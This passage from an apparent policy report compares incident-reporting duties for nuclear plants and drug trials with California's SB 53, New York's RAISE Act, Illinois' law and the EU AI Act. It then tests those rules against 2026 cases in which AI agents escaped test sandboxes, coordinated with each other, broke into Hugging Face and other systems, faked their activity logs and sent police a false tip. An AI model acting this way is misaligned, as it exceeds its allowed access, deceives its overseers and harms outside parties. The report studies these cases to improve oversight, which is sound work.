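The updates must include any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If one of the auxiliary pumps had failed to start, for example, the plant would have to say so at once, even if it didn't yet know why. The NRC can also ask the plant to keep the phone line open. If conditions worsened and operators declared an emergency, the one-hour deadline would start then.

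The company must also call the NRC within four hours of an event that bears on public health or safety if it plans a news release about the event or notifies another government agency.

The written report must give the cause of each failure, if known, the manufacturer and model number of each component that failed, and how the staff discovered the problem. It must also cover any human error, which other equipment could have done the same job, what the company will change, and earlier similar events at the plant. An engineer who knows nuclear plants in general, but not this one, must be able to follow it.

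This level of detail lets other plants check whether they have the same pump or the same weakness in their procedures. The reports are designed for both learning and accountability, a combination Wei and Heim found to be rare. Companies may still write them cautiously, since the NRC can start enforcement based on a report.

Now suppose the company investigates and finds a manufacturing flaw in a relay that controls the auxiliary pumps. The relay worked that night, but the same model may be installed at a dozen other plants. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements*, an index of the agency's reporting rules, lists a separate set for defects, known as Part 21, which applies to suppliers as well as plants. The relay's maker generally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect. If it concludes that the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, it must notify the NRC within two days after a director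 or responsible officer learns of that conclusion, and send a written report within 30 days. A director or officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can personally face a civil penalty. The plant doesn't have to report the defect again if its event report already covers it.

### Inspectors on site

In addition to receiving reports, the NRC stations two resident inspectors at each operating plant, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. They work at the plant full time, so they can watch a repair, read the control-room log or ask an operator about a noise. If a plant failed to report a shutdown, an inspector would very probably notice.

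The plant must give these inspectors an office and immediate access to the site. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) suggests an office of 250 square feet. Staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The FDA does not permanently station inspectors at most food and drug factories, and no government does so at an AI company.

The NRC is cutting back on inspections, though not on the number of resident inspectors. In March 2026 it voted for changes that reduce routine inspection hours by 38% when combined with changes from 2025 and others proposed for security. It argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections found very little. In April it approved a plan to cut the resources for security inspections by about half. Fewer findings could mean that plants are safe, but they don't show how plants would operate with fewer inspections.

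### How many reports, and what happens to companies that don't file them

The NRC expects about 563 telephone notifications a year from power plants, fuel facilities, research reactors and companies that use radioactive materials, according to *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, a summary of an official notice from 2026. The NRC estimates that these notifications take 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each. That is little work for early warning, though the estimate leaves out the time engineers spend deciding whether an event must be reported and writing the full report.

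Very few reported events are serious. The NRC's report for 2025 described nine "abnormal occurrences", its term for events with major significance for public health or safety, according to *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report* (2026). The two counts don't cover exactly the same licence holders, but they suggest that the NRC receives reports of about 60 events for each one it classifies as an abnormal occurrence. If licence holders had to report only events that caused serious harm, the NRC would know about only a small fraction of them.

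The NRC took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions (those for more serious violations) against companies and individuals in 2025, and 73 in 2024, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. These cover violations of all kinds, including failures to report. The NRC can fine a company more than $350,000 a day for each violation, and it can suspend or revoke a licence. A wilful violation can be a crime. As with drugs, losing permission to operate is probably the strongest threat, because an idle reactor earns nothing and still costs a lot to maintain.

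### The nuclear rules are under revision

The NRC tightened its event reporting rules in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry has pressed it to relax them since. The NRC relaxed some of them in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), a rule that cut reports on events "of little or no safety significance". In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring calls about events that are not emergencies. The NRC agreed in 2021 to examine whether those calls were an unnecessary burden. Its staff then drafted a rule that would eliminate some of the triggers for the calls, and Furstenau (2024) sent it to the commissioners for approval in *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*.

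The pressure increased in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadline for final rules as 18 months, which ran out on November 23, 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes the NRC's September 2026 proposal to change the reports for non-emergency events, clarify the rules on defects and reduce routine paperwork. If the proposal follows the 2024 staff draft, plants will no longer have to make some of the four- and eight-hour calls.

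These changes had probably not taken effect by early December. *NRC Shuffles Nuclear License Update Calendar and Label* says the public could comment until November 9. That left the NRC only two weeks to consider the comments before the order's deadline. The agency had also fallen behind on other rules. On October 22 it finalised a rule on the test data that applicants may use to get a licence, which *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the order.

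Dropping some calls may be reasonable, because a resident inspector may already know about the event and a phone call takes up an operator's time while the plant is in an unusual state. But without the calls, inspectors need enough time to notice these events themselves, and the NRC is also reducing inspection hours.

Under either the industry's petition or the NRC's proposal, plants would still have to call about emergencies. The NRC's new licensing framework for commercial reactors has its own notification requirement, the eCFR's *§ 53.1630 Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

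## What state and European laws require of frontier AI developers

Most reporting duties in the food, drug, chemical and nuclear industries come from federal law, while those of frontier AI developers come from three states and the EU. California acted first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording, so what companies must report depends on the same definitions in all three states.

### California's SB 53

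California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, and the legislature wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

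California's SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later rounds of training, so a company can cross the threshold by training an older model further. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

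| Duty | Who | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Always on the website, with changes explained within 30 days | Public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
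| Event report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent event report | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A company explains in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics to cover, such as cybersecurity and the response to critical safety incidents, but it sets no safety standard for the company to meet. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. A promise in the framework to tell the state about near misses would therefore be enforceable, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they promise.

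The basic transparency report need only cover the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and how to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can include all this in the longer document that many already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

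A company can publish its transparency report on the day it releases a model, so officials may have no time to study the report beforehand. The FDA, by contrast, gets a drug sponsor's data at least 30 days before the first human trial.

The summaries of internal use cover models that the public may not have seen yet. Companies send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, and the summaries stay confidential. But SB 53 requires a summary only of "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that made no assessment in a quarter would have nothing to send. The company can also choose a longer interval if it is reasonable and the company tells the agency in writing.

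### What counts as a critical safety incident

An event report is due only after a critical safety incident. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- **Tampering or theft.** Someone gains "unauthorized access to" a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
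- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception.** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the first three definitions, a company does not have to report an incident until someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was injured as a result. The catastrophe category also covers only cases in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes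 the control of its developer or user. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $900 million from pension accounts, the loss would fall below the category's damage threshold.

Only the deception category covers near misses, and its criteria are hard to meet. The model has to deceive its own developer, so the category does not apply if the model breaks into another company's computers but hides nothing from its developer. The developer also has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which it might have commercial reasons to deny.

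The legislature chose this narrow trigger when it amended the bill to answer opponents, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill. Lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

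The bill's section on whistleblowers still has a broader definition, which includes theft of the weights that causes only a loss of property. The section protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general. This gives California a source of information besides the company but doesn't widen what the company itself must report.

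### What the report contains and what California can do with it

The codified text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four items for a report:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

A company could cover the required items in a paragraph. They don't include the cause, the name of the model, the number of people affected or what the company has done to prevent a repeat. A nuclear plant's written report, by comparison, must give the model number of each component that failed. The AI company may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

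The 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. SB 53 does not specify how much the company must know before it has "discovered" one, which could matter if the company spends weeks investigating whether a model caused an injury.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a developer, demand its logs or stop it from using the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary without company names.

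Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, a feature the California Governor's Office (2025) emphasised when Newsom signed the bill. This could help when the people harmed know that an AI model was involved, but they may not know which one, and the office that receives their reports does not have to review them.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and about 0.003% for one with revenue of $30 billion. A frontier developer below that threshold cannot be fined under this provision, so its duty to report lacks one of the five parts, the penalty. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a frontier model, but had few sales, would face no fine for withholding an event report.

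SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, if the federal requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A company that chose this route would break California law if it then failed to follow the federal document, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding. The joint NIST, NSA and CISA guidance of October 2026 might be a candidate, since one of its practices is to notify the government, but California would have to decide whether the guidance's reporting standards are strict enough.

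The definition of a critical safety incident could stay narrow for some time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the statute requires it to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking for a stronger law in August 2026, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The legislature doesn't appear to have changed the incident definition since then.

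### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced most of its text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53, but differs in several other ways:

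- Companies have 72 hours to report an incident. The clock starts when they determine that one has occurred, or earlier, when they learn enough to reasonably believe so.
- A large developer must describe its safety practices "in detail" in its framework.
- A large developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the state's agreement.
- The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
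- A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years.

The 72-hour rule leaves less room for delay than California's, because a company can't wait to finish its investigation if the facts already support a reasonable belief. But if nobody has been hurt, usually no report is due, so the shorter deadline makes no difference.

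The disclosure statement resembles the registration of a food factory. It lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Large developers must also pay the cost of running the law, so New York's regulator will not depend entirely on the state budget.

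New York's most important addition may be the power to make rules. The office that runs the law can consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. It could probably require companies to explain causes and file follow-up reports without new legislation, but it could not change the definition of a critical safety incident, which is in the statute. California lawmakers removed a provision from their bill that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

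New York is also preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. The Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, and its new digital office will receive the reports.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses California's definition of an incident, but adopts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and larger fines. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement like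 New York's, but they must renew it every year.

The audits begin in January 2028, as does the duty to publish a framework. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

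The auditor checks whether the company has followed the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The audit does not directly cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the act. The auditor may still come across an unreported incident, because the company must follow its own framework, including the part that explains how it identifies and responds to incidents. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe. Even so, the audit is the closest any of the three state laws comes to having an outsider look inside the company, as resident inspectors do at a nuclear plant.

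### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of the US threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The European Commission can add models below the threshold or exempt models above it.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model while the company is still training it. The state laws do not require a company to tell officials that it has begun training a particular model.

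Article 55 of the Act sets the main duties for developers of these models. They must test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. They must report "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or list in detail what a report must include.

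The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Because the Code isn't itself a law, any fine from the Commission would be for breaching the Act.

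Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on what the model can do, how the company assessed its risks and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. This is a pre-market submission, unlike the public reports that California requires, but the company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

After a serious incident, the deadline for a signatory's first report depends on the harm:

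| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A major breach of cybersecurity, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health or fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must eventually describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, and set out what it has done or recommends doing. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also tell its customers how to report incidents to it, and keep its records for at least five years. The resulting reports are much closer to a nuclear plant's written event report than California's short statement is.

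The AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One serious injury is enough, and the model need not be the direct cause. Property damage does not have to reach $1 billion.

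The Act's definition of "serious incident" covers failures of an "AI system", which is a finished product such as a recruitment tool. The product's maker may have bought the underlying model from another company. The definition suits Article 73, which requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It suits Article 55 less well, because that article applies the same term to model developers, who may never hear about a failure in a customer's product.

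It is also unclear how the definition applies to tests. A developer could argue that a model in testing isn't yet part of an AI system, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But a model that can browse the internet and run programs looks much like a system, even if its developer says it is only being tested. Under the Code, companies are also expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The argument for requiring a report seems stronger when the model being tested is already on sale.

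The Code's signatories have committed to report theft of a model's weights within five days, but the Act's definition does not mention such theft. A company that hasn't signed the Code might argue that it must report a theft only if it leads to one of the four listed results.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, that would be $900 million, 900 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

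### The same accident under each law

Suppose that an AI agent escapes its developer's control, breaks into the network of a hospital in Dublin and locks the staff out of their records. A patient dies because doctors can't see which drugs she is allergic to. The model is above all the thresholds and on sale in the EU, and its developer is a large one that has signed the Code. At noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer learns both of the death and that its model was responsible. The latest dates for its reports would be as follows:

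- **Tuesday, March 2, noon.** If other patients are still in danger, all three states require the company to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.
- **Wednesday, March 3.** The AI Office must have a report if the lockout counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Thursday, March 4, noon.** New York and Illinois must have theirs.
- **Thursday, March 11.** The AI Office must have a report of the death, even if the lockout did not qualify as a disruption of infrastructure.
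- **Tuesday, March 16.** California must have its report.

Now suppose the doctors find a paper copy of the patient's records in time and nobody gets hurt. The company would not have to report this to California, New York or Illinois unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It might still have to report to the EU, for instance because of the disruption or the breach of patients' privacy. The agent behaves the same way in both versions, so engineers could learn as much from the second as from the first.

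### China and South Korea

China regulates public AI services but has no separate reporting regime for frontier models. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the content, correct the model and report the problem, but the measures set no deadline in hours. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a "relatively major" incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These rules can apply to AI companies, but only when an incident harms networks, systems or data, so a model that deceived its developer without causing such harm would probably not trigger them.

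South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties cover advanced AI systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train. The companies responsible must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident. A company that neglects these duties can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

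### The AI laws beside a drug rule and a nuclear rule

The deadlines in the state laws are not unusually long. California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, as the FDA gives drug sponsors for most trial safety reports, and New York and Illinois give them only three days. The state laws differ more from the older industries' rules in what triggers a report, how much it must contain and what the authority can do to a company that does not report. The EU's rules are closer to the older industries' on all three, though companies can still dispute whether the rules apply to a model in testing.

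| Rule | Can a report be due before anyone is hurt? | Deadline | What the report must explain | Strongest sanction for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only for deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe, or for property damage above $1 billion | 15 days | What happened and why it qualifies | Fine of $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | As in California, unless the regulator adds more | Fine of $3 million for a repeat violation |
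| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours | As in California | Fine of $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for example after a serious disruption of infrastructure | 2 to 15 days | Chain of events, root cause and corrective measures | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model from the market |
| Drug trial safety report | Yes, if laboratory findings suggest a significant risk | 15 days, or 7 for an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening | The reaction or finding, with an analysis of similar earlier reports | End of the trial |
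| Automatic shutdown of a running reactor | Yes | 4 hours by phone, 60 days in writing | Causes, failed components, human errors and planned changes | Loss of the operating licence |

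## How the AI incidents of 2026 fared under the rules

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the agents. No law clearly required anyone to report any of these incidents. Governments found out anyway, sometimes within a day and sometimes after months, depending mainly on when the developer noticed and what it chose to do.

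### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that it never intended to release. For the test, the company switched off some of its usual safeguards and ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test.

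METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with the research group Redwood Research. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to message each other, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August, but nobody was injured.

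OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- **May.** Agents in training begin leaving messages for each other on an internal server, and by May 26 some have reached the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this at about that time.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking test but advise that the test can continue.
- **July 5.** After a second alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of the server. They take it offline, and testing resumes on July 7.
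- **July 11 to 13.** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announces the breach.
- **July 17.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data.
- **July 19.** A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents again.
- **July 20.** OpenAI compares evidence with Hugging Face and realises that its own agents were probably responsible.
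- **July 21.** OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to connect it with its own test and announced it one day later, so a duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have changed almost nothing.

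A duty to report near misses might have changed more. On July 5, six days before the agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI knew that they had taken over part of the system meant to contain them. It told the maker of the server software about the flaw the next day, but no law required it to tell a government. Testing resumed two days later, so a regulator might not have read a report and reacted in time. But somebody senior at OpenAI would probably have had to approve the report, and the company concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

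OpenAI's voluntary report is far more detailed than anything California could have demanded. It covers causes, warning signs and planned changes, much as a nuclear plant's written report does. The outside investigation was more limited. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the events of May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded to the incident. A public investigator with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's agreement on what to examine.

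### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic damage, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach only if it counted as deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against each part of the law's definition.

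Arnold and Llerena first consider whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents evaded its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means they could find. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, there was no public evidence that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. But METR's report in late August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

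The definition also excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, which seems too broad because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to make the agents mislead their developer. Arnold and Llerena consider this part of the definition arguably met.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach caused limited financial loss, which Arnold and Llerena consider far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential to cause harm. If every such increase counted, the phrase would exclude very little.

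The state announced its view 16 days before METR published its findings on deception. It might have reached the same conclusion even with those findings, because of the requirement about catastrophic risk. A spokesperson for the emergency office later told Mission Local that the state does not intend SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but it does not explain why an incident like this one should be exempt.

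Arnold and Llerena also object that officials may need a detailed account of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or a higher risk to the public, but are entitled to that account only if it did. In practice the developer judges first, and it has both the logs and a commercial interest in the answer. The chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

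If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to send California a short statement, and by then its own announcement was already public.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

EU officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Euronext. OpenAI's notice therefore met even the five-day deadline that the EU's Code of Practice sets for major cybersecurity breaches. But Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

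The fact that OpenAI filed a report does not settle whether the law required one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company has little to lose by filing in a doubtful case. Whether the law requires a report matters for the next incident, when a company may prefer not to file one.

Lawyers disagree about two things. The first is whether the breach caused a kind of harm that counts under the AI Act. Nobody died or fell seriously ill, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was no obvious violation of fundamental rights. The remaining category is serious harm to property, and the Act does not say whether "property" includes private code, data or the working order of a company's servers.

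Draft EU guidance on a different group of products, high-risk AI systems, gives some idea of how officials judge seriousness. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the criteria include the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, so the damage to its systems was probably temporary. But a company cannot make copied code secret again, so if confidential information counts as property, the damage could be permanent even when every server works.

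The Commission has tried to answer the question in guidelines for general-purpose models, which state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines aren't binding. A court could decide that the Commission had stretched the definition. But OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, so it would still have had difficulty defending a decision not to report.

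The other disagreement is about the unreleased research model. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, argues that no duty applied because the model was being tested internally and had not been released. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its incident-reporting duty applies to developers of models already on the market.

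That argument does not account for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. According to OpenAI's report, agents running on GPT-5.6 also executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data. OpenAI could reply that the research model caused most of the damage, and that its test version of GPT-5.6 Sol lacked safeguards that the commercial version has. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this phrase seems to mean a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned one.

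Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees with cep and argues that the breach was reportable, though future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses only internally. The case for a duty looks slightly stronger here because a commercial model was involved. If the research model had broken out alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting, even with the same damage to Hugging Face. This is an odd result, since companies know least about their newest models and may test them with fewer safeguards.

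The same uncertainty surrounds an earlier case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki in May. Reuters revealed OpenAI's involvement in September. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, but neither has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied.

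### Slow to notice and slow to tell

Other incidents came to light in different ways. The table gives the delays that are known.

| Incident | How it came to light | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach, then OpenAI identified its agents | 9 days before OpenAI made the connection, then 1 day before it told the public |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | Reuters reported OpenAI's involvement | About 4 months from the event to public knowledge |
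| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI discovered it and later told the government | 1 month from discovery to telling the government |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | Nearly 2 months before Google told the public |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | Anthropic disclosed it | Up to 5 months from the first application to public disclosure |
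| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | Anthropic discovered it and told the police | About 2 months to detect, then 1 or 2 weeks to tell the police |

In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip, and the police criticised the company for it, according to Hoefer. The visa case may have involved a similar delay. The model filed its incomplete applications in May and August, which suggests Anthropic had not noticed the first ones when it ran the later tests. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

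The delay in the Medicare case came after the incident had been discovered. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The rules for drug trials and nuclear plants, like the EU's Code, leave less room for such a delay because they call for early notice, with details to follow. The Australian government could have checked the portal for damage without knowing exactly what had gone wrong inside OpenAI.

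A reporting deadline that runs from discovery addresses only this second kind of delay. A deadline that ran from the event would also press companies to watch their agents more closely. But a company that discovered an old incident would already be breaking the law, which would give it a reason to stay silent. Duties to monitor agents and keep logs would address slow detection more directly.

The Gemini case also raises the problem of who must report, because an outside laboratory was running the test when the model broke into the three companies. SB 53 requires only the developer to report, so a tester that learned of the break-ins first would not have to tell the state, or even Google, unless its contract required it.

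None of these cases clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. The visa applications seem to fit the definition of a control incident in the voluntary federal guidance, as Hoefer notes. But Anthropic's disclosure came before the agencies published that definition, and just before the White House demanded immediate notice of such incidents.

Some attempts cause even less visible harm. GovAI mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. If a project's maintainers catch such code before anyone installs it, the incident causes no injury or serious damage, but it could still reveal a weakness that later agents exploit.

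The list of known cases is probably incomplete. KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove that their models had stayed contained. Google DeepMind's and Meta's models have since been found to have broken into outside systems. Part of the rise in known incidents may therefore come from companies looking harder for them, or becoming more willing to disclose them after OpenAI did so first.

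### The official investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Even if no report was due, as the emergency office believes, SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI promised monitoring in its framework but did not carry it out in June and July, Bonta could seek a penalty. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

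In August, the European Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the AI Act's rules for these developers (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests specifically about the breaches. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

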